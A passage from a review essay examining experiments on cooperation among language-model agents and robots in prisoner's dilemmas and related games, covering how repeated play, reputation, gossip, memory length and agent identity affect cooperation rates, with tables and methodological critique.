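Newer experiments cover repeated games and robots separately. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 126 people play prisoner's dilemmas of indefinite length with a GPT-5.2 chatbot that could talk to them. Cooperation was high and at first about the same as between people, but the experiment had no robot condition. In *How Embodiment Shapes Trust and Engagement*, Biswas and Murray compared a humanoid robot, Pepper, with the voice assistant Alexa. Their 71 participants trusted Pepper somewhat more, with average ratings of 4.18 for Pepper and 3.87 for Alexa. But they played rock-paper-scissors, where one player wins only if the other loses, so they had no opportunity to cooperate.

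People's responses to a body may also change as they get used to it. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) describes a longer study by Van Maris and colleagues in which people tended to trust a robot more in later sessions than in earlier ones. Familiarity could produce the same increase with a text agent. An experimenter would need to bring the same people back to both kinds of partner, because a single session can't separate a lasting effect of the body from the novelty of meeting a robot.

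## Language models that keep or change their partners

The experiments with robots and text agents varied the partner's body and kept the rules of the game the same. Researchers who work with language models instead use agents without bodies and vary how long each agent keeps the same partner. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared single games, games with a constant partner and games with a new partner in every round.

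### Four dilemmas, with one partner or many

Six models took part: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasoned before answering and one that did not. The instructions told each model to earn as many points as it could. They left out the games' usual names to discourage models from reciting familiar strategies, although Gemini recognised the prisoner's dilemma anyway in one published answer. The models played four games:

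- A prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.
- A public goods game, in which three players each keep a point or pay it into a pot. The pot grows by half and the players share it equally.
- The traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers differ, the player with the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets it minus 2. Each player therefore wants to go just below the other, which in theory drives both down to 2.
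- A trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

In the repeated games, the continuation probability w was 0.8, and the models saw the last three rounds. When partners changed, each model met randomly chosen players in every round, and the prompt listed each player's recent moves under a fixed label such as "Agent #10". A fuller version also showed what those players' earlier partners had done, and what the partners of those partners had done. The agents therefore kept their identities and records when their partners changed.

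The scores below run from 0, the payoff if everyone defects, to 1, the payoff if everyone cooperates. The figures for each dilemma are rescaled from the published average payoffs.

| | Single game | Constant partner | New partners, simple record | New partners, fuller record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Public goods game | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
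| Traveller's dilemma | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Trust game | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.23 |

In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, the score equals the share of cooperative moves, because each one adds the same amount to the total payoff. In the trust game, it equals the share of times the first player invested, because a second player who keeps the returns leaves the first player with less but doesn't change the total.

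None of these models had a body, so repeated play with the same partner can raise cooperation a great deal without embodiment. The experiment doesn't show whether a body would add to cooperation, because no condition included one.

It also doesn't separate the future from the past. A model in a repeated game could expect further rounds and could also see earlier ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, it made little difference whether constant partners saw two, three or four rounds back, but Tewolde and colleagues did not try hiding the past altogether. (Much longer histories can reduce cooperation, as the next section explains.)

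The models could also cooperate without meeting again. In single games, the average reached 0.70 when players could let a mediator choose their move. The mediator's published plan could make cooperation depend on how many players had handed over their move. The average reached 0.80 when players could sign a contract that attached payments to each move.

### How a record can replace a lasting partner

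With the payoffs in this prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat requires w to be at least 1/2, so 0.8 is more than enough. Players who see only the last three rounds eventually lose sight of the original defection. The punishment may continue anyway, because the punishing moves are also defections and stay in view, but even three rounds of it are enough to make defection unprofitable. A player who defects gains 1 point now and can expect to lose 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51, or about 1.95 points, over the next three rounds.

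In this calculation, the defector loses just as much if later partners, rather than the victim, see the defection and punish it. The difficulty is deciding whom to punish.

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed a rule called image scoring in 1998. A player's score goes up by one when it cooperates and down by one when it defects, and others cooperate with players whose scores are high enough. The score is first-order information because it covers only what the player did, not whom the player did it to.

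Suppose B defects on A, and C then meets B and defects to punish it. C's score falls just as it would if C had exploited an innocent partner, so the next player may punish C. C is safer cooperating with B and leaving the punishment to someone else. Players who do this, called second-order free riders, cooperate with everyone, including defectors. If enough players do this, defectors go unpunished.

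The standing rule, described by the economist Robert Sugden in 1986, avoids the problem. A player loses its good standing only by defecting on a partner in good standing, so C can punish B without penalty. To apply this rule, an observer has to know B's standing when C met it, which depends on whom B had defected on, and so on back through earlier encounters. The fuller record supplies some of this higher-order information.

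Tewolde and colleagues prove that, if w is high enough, players can sustain any outcome that is better for all of them than the equilibrium of the single game, either through repetition or through reputation with a complete higher-order record. The equilibrium is subgame perfect, so nobody gains by departing from the plan, even after someone else has. A first-order record guarantees only a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by defecting first, but players might not want to carry out the punishment if someone did. The proof gives the same weaker guarantee for any record that covers only a limited number of rounds, which includes all the records in the experiment. Universal defection is also an equilibrium in all these cases.

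So in theory the models have a reason to cooperate under either arrangement, and if anything a stronger one with the fuller record, but they did worst with the fuller record.

### Why the models made poor use of records

Language models seem to understand a simple reputation. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models in single prisoner's dilemmas against strangers with image scores between −5 and +5. Models trained to reason step by step cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones, and ordinary instruction-following models 37 points more often. Telling the models that their own choice would go on a public record had a smaller effect, raising cooperation by 12 and 4 points respectively.

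The models in the larger experiment punished bad records, defecting 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. But they did not properly reward good records, and cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. When Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify the models' written reasoning, uncertainty about other players came up in 58 per cent of decisions under reputation. Reciprocity came up occasionally with a constant partner and never with changing ones.

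A single defector can also affect more players when partners change. With constant partners it spoils only its own game, but with changing partners it meets many players, and each one that retaliates gets a defection on its own record. A simple record doesn't show the next partner whether that defection was retaliation or exploitation. Tewolde and colleagues mention that a few uncooperative players might be enough to ruin everyone's interactions, which would resemble the contagious punishment in Kandori's theory.

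The fuller record should prevent such misunderstandings, but it is hard to read. The prompt lists each player's recent games, then nests the opponent's earlier games inside each of those, and so on. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that either the extra information or the way they presented it did more harm than good. They note that people also seem to prefer simple first-order rules when judging reputations. An earlier experiment with people found more giving under indirect than direct reciprocity, but its participants were passing on help they had received, which is closer to generalized reciprocity.

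Surprisingly, reputation with the simple record worked better in the prisoner's dilemma when further rounds were less likely. The score was 0.54 at w = 0.7, 0.41 at w = 0.8 and 0.32 at w = 0.9. This may be partly due to how Tewolde and colleagues calculated the averages. They ran a fixed number of rounds and gave later rounds less weight, to reflect the chance that a real game would have ended by then. The first three rounds carry about two-thirds of the weight at w = 0.7 but only about a third at w = 0.9. If cooperation declined once players had records, as the models' behaviour towards partners without a record suggests, the average would be higher at a low w even if the models played identically at every w.

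### When better-scoring models spread

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which users move to whichever models earn more. All six models started with equal shares of users, and the simulation ran for 1,000 steps. With constant partners, the average score rose from 0.59 to 0.99. In single games it fell from 0.07 to 0.02, because the few models that sometimes cooperated lost users.

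Only the models' shares of the population changed in this simulation; the models themselves did not learn. The gain came largely from removing weak players. In the traveller's dilemma, for instance, the final population earned the full 5 points per round, while GPT-4o and Qwen would have earned fewer than 3 against it, so they must have almost disappeared. When partners stay the same, a model that exploits others soon loses their cooperation, while models that cooperate with each other keep earning. The result is encouraging for repeated games, but the simulation included only these six models, so it does not show how well an agent built specifically to exploit them would do.

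Reputation has no equivalent figure because the simulation requires each model's payoff against each other model, and those payoffs have no clear meaning when a player's treatment depends on what it did to third parties. The 0.99 for constant partners is therefore not comparable with the 0.32 for changing ones.

### Whether the chance of another round matters

Tewolde and colleagues report that repeated play was insensitive to w. In the prisoner's dilemma with a constant partner, the score was 0.86 at w = 0.7, 0.77 at w = 0.8 and 0.84 at w = 0.9. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, found the opposite in a series of tournaments. They told the models that each match had a 10, 25 or 75 per cent chance of ending after each round, and used the conventional payoffs. The table shows how often each model cooperated.

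| Model | w = 0.9 | w = 0.75 | w = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 63% | 47% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81% | 80% | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 77% | 2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88% | 87% | 96% |

Comparing the ranges of w with the theory resolves most of the disagreement. With Tewolde and colleagues' payoffs, tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation from w = 1/2, and every repeated game they ran was above that. A model that followed the theory perfectly could therefore cooperate just as much at 0.7 as at 0.9. Their models also responded strongly to whether the game was repeated, cooperating only 10 per cent of the time in single games, where w is 0. With the conventional payoffs the threshold is 2/3, and Payne and Alloui-Cros tested two values above it and one well below, where Gemini's behaviour changed dramatically.

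The smaller drop between 0.9 and 0.75 is harder to interpret because the opponents also changed. Each tournament started with 24 players, two copies each of two language models and ten hand-coded strategies, such as tit-for-tat, permanent retaliation and random play. Over five phases, strategies that scored well gained copies and those that scored badly lost them. In the tournament with the newer models at w = 0.9, random play and a strategy that alternated between cooperating and defecting died out. At w = 0.75 the population never changed, so both survived to the end. Gemini 2.5 Flash therefore met more opponents that defected often in the shorter games, and a model that punishes defection would have cooperated less even if it had ignored w. GPT-4o mini faced the same change and its cooperation rate hardly moved, but it was also more forgiving. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament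 only once, so the drop could also be due to chance.

Opponents can't explain the collapse at w = 0.25, because three-quarters of those matches ended after one round, before a player had anything to react to. Gemini defected almost every time. GPT-4o mini's rise to 96 per cent probably has a similar cause, since it nearly always opened by cooperating and seldom had a defection to punish in such short matches. Cooperating so often hurt it, and it was gone by the third phase, while Gemini ended with 16 of the 24 places.

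The models also had to explain each move. Payne and Alloui-Cros had two language models classify a sample of about 3,200 explanations and kept the labels on which both agreed. The Gemini models referred to the length of the game in 65 per cent of explanations at w = 0.9, 55 per cent at w = 0.75 and 99 per cent at w = 0.25. For the OpenAI models the figures were 58, 43 and 30 per cent, the last from only ten explanations. (Payne and Alloui-Cros also give overall rates of 94 and 76 per cent, which are too high to match this breakdown.)

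A model can mention the future without acting on it. In one explanation, GPT-4o mini noted a 75 per cent chance that the game was about to end, then cooperated to build trust. With Gemini, the reasoning and the choice seem more closely connected. At w = 0.75, the Gemini models cooperated in 63 per cent of the moves where they mentioned the game's length and 82 per cent of those where they did not. In the only sampled case where Gemini mentioned it and still cooperated at w = 0.25, it had miscalculated the expected length as four rounds instead of 1.33, and four rounds would have made cooperation worthwhile. This is only one case, but it's hard to explain if the reasoning had no effect on the choice.

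The prompt can also affect how much future rounds influence a model's choices. Jung and colleagues had Qwen3-8B play 30-round games against generous and exploitative programs. It cooperated 53 percentage points more often with the generous ones. The gap grew to 80 points when they told the model, in one added sentence, that the best move in one round may not give the highest total over the whole game. The rules and the number of rounds stayed the same. An experimenter who gave one group of agents a prompt about long-term partnership and another group only a table of payoffs could therefore cause the groups to cooperate at different rates even if w were the same for both.

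### Partners that nobody can trace

In the reputation games, each agent had a number that let others track it across rounds. Jung and colleagues also studied societies without such labels. Five copies of the same small model all played one another in ten-round matches, and repeated this in further episodes. The agents could see the current match and an unlabelled record of moves from earlier episodes, but they couldn't tell whether they had met a partner before. They knew that each match would last exactly ten rounds.

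In some societies, two of the five agents had instructions to remain cooperative and forgive occasional defections. Among the reasoning models, the other three agents then cooperated 9 percentage points more often than agents in societies without these instructions, and they first defected about 0.6 rounds later. Among the instruction-following models, the other three cooperated 10 points less often and first defected about 1.4 rounds earlier. The effect also varied by model, with cooperation rising 14 points for Qwen and 12 for DeepSeek but only 1 for Olmo.

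Each uninstructed agent played half its matches against the forgiving agents. Reasoning models may therefore have cooperated more because of direct reciprocity within a match, and the others may have cooperated less because they exploited partners who seldom punish. Jung and colleagues did not run the same societies with named agents, so the experiment shows that cooperation can respond to kinder partners under anonymity, but not how much anonymity reduces cooperation.

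### Gossip between agents that never meet again

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes that kind of comparison for shared information. In its game, a donor can give up a little so that a recipient gains more. Agents take turns in the two roles, and no pair meets twice, so direct reciprocity is impossible. In one condition, only the donor and the recipient learn what the donor did. In the other, the recipient also posts a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to criticism. Each community consists of copies of a single model.

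| Model | Cooperation without gossip | Cooperation with gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

The increase fits the theory. Without gossip, a donor's choice has no later consequences, so a self-interested donor should always refuse. With gossip, cooperation can be an equilibrium if agents weight the next round at least c/b times as much as the present one, where c is the donor's cost and b the recipient's benefit. The same condition applies to direct reciprocity between two players who keep meeting. When Zhu and colleagues lowered the weight from the 0.99 used in the main runs, DeepSeek's reasoning model generally cooperated less, whereas Tewolde and colleagues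 found the opposite for reputation.

Differences between the experiments could explain why reputation worked so much better here. Tewolde and colleagues seem to have mixed their six models in the reputation games, whereas here each agent met only agents running the same model. The messages also included the witness's opinion of an action, while agents given a list of past moves had to interpret the moves themselves. Zhu and colleagues tested this second difference by replacing the messages with a 1 or a 0. When the agents had no agreed meaning for the signal, cooperation fell sharply for most models. Even with an agreed meaning, several models did worse than with full messages.

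The agents' prompts also explained how to find an equilibrium, and the agents wrote reflections after each round that they could consult later. Without that explanation, DeepSeek's reasoning model and o4-mini still cooperated fully, but Llama 4 Maverick and Kimi-K2 cooperated less. Without the reflections, Kimi-K2 and Qwen stopped cooperating, so a public record alone was not enough for the weaker models.

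Gossip also helped the agents deal with a defector. When Zhu and colleagues added an agent that always defected and never posted messages, the others criticised it and cooperated with it far less than with one another. This works only while the defector keeps its name. A later section discusses agents that can discard theirs.

### Reputation combined with a choice of partners

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, built RepuNet, which gives the agents in a multi-agent system (MAS) reputations and lets them use these when choosing partners. Twenty agents, all running GPT-4o mini, began with no connections. Some had instructions to care about the group and others to care about themselves. After each encounter, an agent described its partner, scored it from −1 to 1 and decided whether to stay connected to it. The agent also updated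 a description of its own reputation and could gossip about the partner to others.

Ren and colleagues then removed parts of the system. The agents faced a voluntary energy-saving scheme, an investment game and a prisoner's dilemma with the conventional payoffs. The table shows cooperation in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
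|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Without reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Without either | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Removing gossip made little difference, so these agents did not need to share information. Each could rely on its own written judgement of the partners it had met, which makes the result closer to direct reciprocity than the word "reputation" suggests. About 90 per cent of the gossip in the energy-saving scheme was positive, so it may have contained few warnings.

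The full system also changed who met whom. Cooperative agents formed dense clusters and cut their links to defectors, whereas agents without reputations had no written judgements to guide their connections. Cooperation could have risen because agents acted to protect their reputations, because cooperators ended up playing mostly with one another, or both. Ren and colleagues did not run a version in which agents kept their written judgements but met partners at random, which would have separated these effects. As with the learning agents that chose partners by their last move, partner choice may explain much of the rise in cooperation.

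## Changing how much language models remember

A stateless model remembers only what a program puts back into its prompt, so experimenters can set the exact length of its memory and even rewrite its contents. Most of the language-model games described so far used short records. Tewolde and colleagues, for example, showed their models the last three rounds. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried nine record lengths between zero and eighty rounds and found that long records often reduced cooperation.

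### From no history to eighty rounds

Liu and colleagues tested seven open models released between 2023 and 2025. Copies of the same model played one another, always with the same partners, in a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a traveller's dilemma and a trust game. Games lasted up to 500 rounds. The researchers told each model in the prompt that the chance of another round was w = 0.99, and asked it to maximise its long-run total and write out its reasoning before choosing. The table shows the percentage of cooperative choices in some of these games, averaged over three runs.

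| Model and game | No history | 1 round | 2 rounds | 5 rounds | 20 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47 | 99 | 92 | 36 | 17 | 21 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prisoner's dilemma | 36 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | 0 | 100 | 51 | 47 | 46 | 7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 0 | 73 | 75 | 50 | 13 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, traveller's dilemma | 26 | 98 | 89 | 50 | 62 | 8 |

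Letting models remember one round instead of none usually increased cooperation a great deal. In the prisoner's dilemma, all seven models cooperated at least 99 per cent of the time when they could see one round, and 3 to 82 per cent when they could see none. This fits the theory, since players who can't see the past can't punish a defection. One round is enough to play tit-for-tat, which needs a w of only 1/2 with these payoffs.

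When memory increased from two rounds to eighty, cooperation fell in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. Some of these falls were small, such as Mistral-7B's from 38 to 35 per cent in the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation fell only for GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral-7B. GPT-OSS-20B had the larger fall, from 92.1 to 20.6 per cent. The other five models cooperated almost every time at every memory length from one round to eighty.

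The effect of memory depends on the game as much as on the model. GPT-OSS-120B was one of those five, yet its cooperation in the trust game fell from 93 per cent with two past rounds visible to 7 per cent with eighty.

### Why old defections could matter

Liu and colleagues suggest that an occasional defection provokes retaliation, and that a long record keeps both visible for many rounds. Suppose, for example, that each of two players has a 1 per cent chance of defecting by accident in each round and otherwise cooperates. Two visible rounds contain four moves, so the chance that they include no defection is 0.99⁴, or about 96 per cent. Eighty rounds contain 160 moves, so the chance is 0.99¹⁶⁰, or about 20 per cent. A player that retaliates against any defection it can see would therefore have reason to do so about 4 per cent of the time with the short record and 80 per cent of the time with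 the long one.

The record would then include the retaliation too. A player could avoid this by ignoring everything but the last round, since a long record contains everything in a short one. Longer memory can therefore do harm only if it changes how the models choose.

Liu and colleagues counted words in about 378,000 passages of the models' written reasoning. As the record grew, words such as "trust" and "mutual" became rarer, while words such as "betray" and "risk" stayed about as common. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model has less reason to write about mutual benefit once cooperation has broken down.

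### Rewriting the record

Liu and colleagues ran a better test in the trust game. They kept the record at eighty rounds but replaced the older rounds with invented ones in which both players had cooperated, leaving only the most recent rounds unchanged. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices.

| Model | Two real rounds only | Eighty real rounds | Two real rounds and 78 invented ones |
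|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51 | 7 | 97 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 45 | 2 | 88 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 51 | 10 | 84 |
| Mistral-7B | 38 | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 29 | 3 | 36 |

Prompt length can't explain the decline, since the records in the last two columns are equally long. All five models also cooperated more with the invented history than with two real rounds alone, so a long memory of good behaviour helped. When half of the eighty rounds were real, cooperation returned to 11 per cent for Gemma and 12 per cent for Llama-4-Scout.

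The invented rounds both removed defections and added cooperation. In the traveller's dilemma, Liu and colleagues also tried invented histories that mixed full cooperation with full defection. With two real rounds, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 42 per cent of the time after a purely cooperative history and 3 per cent after a mixed one. Mistral's rate fell from 52 to 29 per cent, but Gemma's fell only from 99 to 94, and the two Llama models cooperated almost every time after either history. Past defections seem to affect some models much more than others.

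### Partners with unequal memories

In another test, an agent that could see two rounds of history played against a copy of itself that could see eighty. Both played the same game, so any difference in cooperation should come from how much of it they could see. In the trust game, the agent with the shorter memory cooperated more in all five models tested. The gap ranged from 10 percentage points for Mistral to 28 for Llama-4-Scout.

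The payoffs in this trust game depend on the player's role, and the published results always have the short-memory agent as player 1, so the role may explain part of the gap. In the public goods game, all players have the same role. When one short-memory agent played with two long-memory agents, its cooperation rate was higher than theirs by 33 points for GPT-OSS-20B, 22 for Mistral and 5 for Gemma. For the two Llama models, the rates differed by less than one point.

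Liu and colleagues describe distrust as contagious. This fits the results for GPT-OSS-20B, whose short-memory agent cooperated less when it had long-memory partners, but not those for Llama-4-Scout. Mixed groups of Llama-4-Scout agents cooperated about 90 per cent of the time, more than groups with only short memories (83 per cent) or only long ones (46 per cent). With three runs per condition, such figures can vary considerably. For groups of GPT-OSS-20B agents with eighty-round memories, the paper gives an average cooperation rate of 5 per cent in one table and 21 per cent in another.

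### Choosing without written reasoning

Liu and colleagues also repeated the games with a prompt that asked only for the choice, without reasoning. For each model, they emphasise the game in which this made the most difference. Llama-3.3-70B, for instance, cooperated in 7 per cent of its trust-game choices with reasoning and an eighty-round record, and in 100 per cent without reasoning. Gemma changed in the opposite direction in the public goods game, contributing 53 per cent of the time with reasoning and never without it.

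The averages over all 28 combinations give a fairer picture. When the number of visible rounds increased from two to eighty, cooperation fell from 77 to 50 per cent with written reasoning and from 75 to 60 per cent without it. Written reasoning seems to strengthen the effect, perhaps because reviewing the past gives a model more reasons to retaliate.

### Training a model to think ahead

Liu and colleagues further trained Mistral-7B on 1,751 passages of reasoning from the public goods game. They selected passages that focused on future rounds, regardless of which move followed. With eighty visible rounds, the retrained model contributed 99.9 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent. It also cooperated more in two games it was not trained on, the traveller's dilemma (96 per cent, up from 17) and the trust game (100 per cent, up from 35).

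This shows that the decline isn't inevitable, even for a small model. It is less clear whether forward-looking reasoning prevented it. The training passages were selected for their style, but 98 per cent of them ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate. Training a second copy on equally cooperative passages that never mention the future would help to separate these explanations. Testing the retrained model against a persistent defector would also help, since a model that had learned to think ahead should stop cooperating there. In the reported games, the retrained model played only copies of itself.

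### Models before and after training to follow instructions

*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up led by the same first author, examined when in training the sensitivity to long records appears. It compared three versions of each of seven small open models. The base version was trained only to predict text, the second was also trained on example answers, and the third was trained further using preferences or rewards. Copies played 200 rounds and could see either the last two or the last forty.

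Across six two-choice games, the longer record lowered cooperation by 11 percentage points in the third version, 8 in the second and 1 in the base version, though it slightly raised cooperation in five of the seven base models. So the training that makes a model useful as an agent may also make a long record more likely to reduce its cooperation with its partner.

However, the base models may be steady partly because they are insensitive to the game's conditions. In a prisoner's dilemma where players pay a cost to benefit the others, the base models cooperated 53 or 54 per cent of the time on average, whether the total benefit was 2.4 or 1.1 times the cost. Models that respond so little to the payoffs may also respond little to their partners' history.

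### Erasing the past partway through

If remembering a partner's defections keeps agents defecting, erasing those memories might restore cooperation. Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues tested this in *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, using four models from OpenAI and Google and the conventional payoffs. Each agent played twenty rounds. After the fourteenth, the experimenters removed the partner's defections from the record, cut the record to the last three or seven rounds, or left it unchanged. Half the agents never saw the record and served as a comparison.

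The table gives the change in cooperation, in percentage points, from the first fourteen rounds to the last six.

| What happened to the record | Agents with a record | Agents without one |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | −10.0 | −0.7 |
| Partner's defections removed | −4.2 | −6.0 |
| Cut to the last three rounds | −7.0 | −1.7 |
| Cut to the last seven rounds | −9.2 | −4.9 |

Cooperation did not recover in any condition. Monoli and colleagues conclude that the agents had settled into a pattern of retaliation that continued after the evidence for it was erased, and that erasing the evidence made the collapse in cooperation worse. The figures do not support the second claim, because among agents with a record, cooperation fell most when the experimenters left the record alone. The changes in the last column differ by more than five points even though those agents had no record to erase, so differences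 of that size can arise by chance.

The opening round accounts for most of the fall in cooperation among agents with an untouched record, and for all of it among agents whose record had the defections removed. Nearly all agents with a record cooperated in that round, before they had seen the partner do anything, and almost none did in the next. That one round raises their average for the first fourteen rounds by six or seven percentage points.

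The more basic problem is that the partner was a program that defected in every round, so an agent had nothing to gain by cooperating again. Agents without a record cooperated twice as often as those with one (34 against 17 per cent), but cooperating with this partner was a mistake, which memory helped the agents with a record to avoid.

The erasure was also incomplete. Some agents wrote reflections on the game, and the experimenters left these in the agents' prompts. Cooperation fell by 8.3 points among agents that wrote reflections and by 2.7 among those that did not. An agent that has written down that its partner can't be trusted may not need the record to keep distrusting it. To find out whether forgetting can repair a relationship, an experimenter would have to erase the reflections too and use a partner that is willing to cooperate. The invented histories in *The Memory Curse* come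 closer to such a test, and cooperation was much higher there.

### A hundred agents on a plane

The agents described so far in this section had fixed partners and no location. In *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) varied how much moving agents could remember. They placed 100 agents, all running Gemini 2.0 Flash, on a square plane with opposite edges joined. Each agent had a position it could change but little else that resembled a body, because it received descriptions of its surroundings as text.

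1. The prompt tells each agent where its neighbours are, up to 50 units away on a plane 500 units wide, and whether each is currently cooperating or defecting.
2. The agent chooses whether to cooperate or defect with all its neighbours, and moves up to 20 units in any direction. It gives a reason after the choice.
3. With a probability of 3 per cent, the program reverses the agent's choice.
4. The agent plays a prisoner's dilemma with every neighbour. The payoffs are T = 2, R = 1, P = −1 and S = −2, and they shrink with distance.

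An agent could remember its last zero, one, two or three encounters with each individual, including any that had since moved away. In one version, every agent also had random scores for five personality traits, such as agreeableness and neuroticism. The table gives averages over 500 steps.

| Encounters remembered | Cooperation, with personalities | Neighbours | Cooperation, without personalities | Neighbours |
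|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 17.6 | 0.96 | 15.8 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 3.8 | 0.83 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 2.7 | 0.75 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 2.5 | 0.51 | 7.1 |

Agents with personalities and no memory formed a large, stable cluster of cooperators. When they remembered one encounter, clusters kept forming and collapsing, and when they remembered three, they scattered into isolated defectors. Hishiki and colleagues say that agents without personalities broadly maintained cooperation, which is fair in comparison, although their cooperation still fell by almost half.

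They attribute the difference to the more suspicious agents. Agreeable agents cooperated more and neurotic ones less, so a mixed population always contains some agents that defect readily, and the others can remember those defections. The reversed choices must also give agents defections to remember. In a cluster where an agent has about 18 cooperating neighbours, at least one of them will defect by accident in roughly 40 per cent of steps. An agent that remembers three encounters can still take that defection into account after the neighbour cooperates again, while an agent without memory cannot.

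Hishiki and colleagues also scored the tone of sentences about the past in the agents' stated reasons, from −1 to +1. The average fell from 0.60 with no memory to −0.24 with memory of three encounters. The drop also appeared in the first 30 steps, which they take as a sign that the model itself interprets memories negatively. But half the agents started as defectors, so there were bad experiences to remember from the beginning. The agents also gave their reasons after choosing, so these reasons may justify the choice without having influenced it.

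### Two meanings of "no memory"

The experiments seem to contradict each other at zero memory. Agents on the plane cooperated at least 90 per cent of the time. In *The Memory Curse*, models without a history cooperated between 3 and 82 per cent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, at most 15 per cent in the trust game and, in six of seven cases, at most 11 per cent in the public goods game.

Visible behaviour is probably the main reason. Even without memory, an agent on the plane can see each neighbour's current behaviour, which is also that neighbour's last move. This is close to the one-round history in *The Memory Curse*, where all seven models cooperated almost every time in the same game.

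The order of the prompt could explain the gap just as well. Hishiki and colleagues asked for a reason after the choice, whereas Liu and colleagues asked for reasoning first. When they asked for the choice alone, their models cooperated 87 to 100 per cent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma with no history. The same models cooperated in no more than 10 per cent of trust-game choices, so this result doesn't hold for every game.

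Moving may also help agents cooperate. Two defectors who meet on the plane each lose a point, while an agent with no neighbours loses nothing, so agents do better if they leave defectors behind. Cooperators gain from every cooperative neighbour, so they have a reason to stay together. Epstein's agents on a grid also cooperated without memory, but their clusters grew through births. Agents on the plane have to choose their neighbours, and they can see each other's strategies, so they know whom to approach. Fixing the agents' positions would show how much movement contributes, and hiding their strategies would test the effect of seeing them.

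The effect of memory also depends on the model. In a public goods game in *Coopshift*, versions with the most training contributed about 63 per cent of the time when the experimenters hid the record of earlier rounds and 41 per cent when they showed it. In *The Memory Curse*, six of seven models contributed far more with two visible rounds than with none. The exception, Mistral-7B, already contributed 66 per cent of the time with no history. A record can give a model that tends to defect reasons to cooperate, but it can mainly give a model that already cooperates with strangers reasons to stop.

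### Giving both groups the same memory

Giving both groups in a study of embodiment the same amount of memory doesn't rule out memory as a confound. A little memory makes reciprocity possible, but the effect of more memory depends on what the agents remember, which a body can change. For example, a robot may drop something or fail to see a signal, and its partner may record this as a defection.

Suppose that robots defect by accident once in a hundred moves and text agents once in a thousand. If both groups remember two rounds, the history a pair remembers will be free of accidents 96 per cent of the time for robots and 99.6 per cent for text agents. If both remember eighty rounds, the figures are 20 and 85 per cent. The robots' more frequent accidents are a real effect of their bodies, but the resulting difference in cooperation might be large with the long memory and almost absent with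 the short one, so it would be safer to test both groups at several memory lengths.

Taking memory away from both groups would not make them equal either. Like the agents on the plane, a robot can infer what its partner has just done from what it sees, such as the partner walking away from an uncharged battery, but a text agent with an empty record has no information about its partner unless the experimenter describes what the partner is doing now.

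## Giving software a lasting identity

A record of past defections deters an agent only if the agent can't come back under a new name. In the gossip experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the other agents could shun a persistent defector because it kept its name throughout. A robot would need a new body, or at least a different appearance, to escape its record, but a software agent may need only a new registration.

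Several companies want to register and rate agents under what they call "Know Your Agent", loosely modelled on the "Know Your Customer" rules that banks follow to identify customers. Experian, a credit-reporting company, is developing a system that would link each agent to a verified consumer and keep a registry of trust scores based on agents' behaviour over time, according to The Paypers' *Experian launches Agent Trust for agentic commerce*. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes five checks on an agent, including who is responsible for it, what it is able to do, what it is allowed to do, and who can stop it or correct its mistakes.

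Banks already have trouble telling agents apart. Biometric Update's *Socure launches Agent Intelligence to verify who's behind AI agents* (2026) reports that large American banks now find outside agents at work in customers' accounts, most of which log in with the customer's own password. To the bank, such an agent looks exactly like the customer. Morgan Stanley has begun to block outside agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi restrict them.

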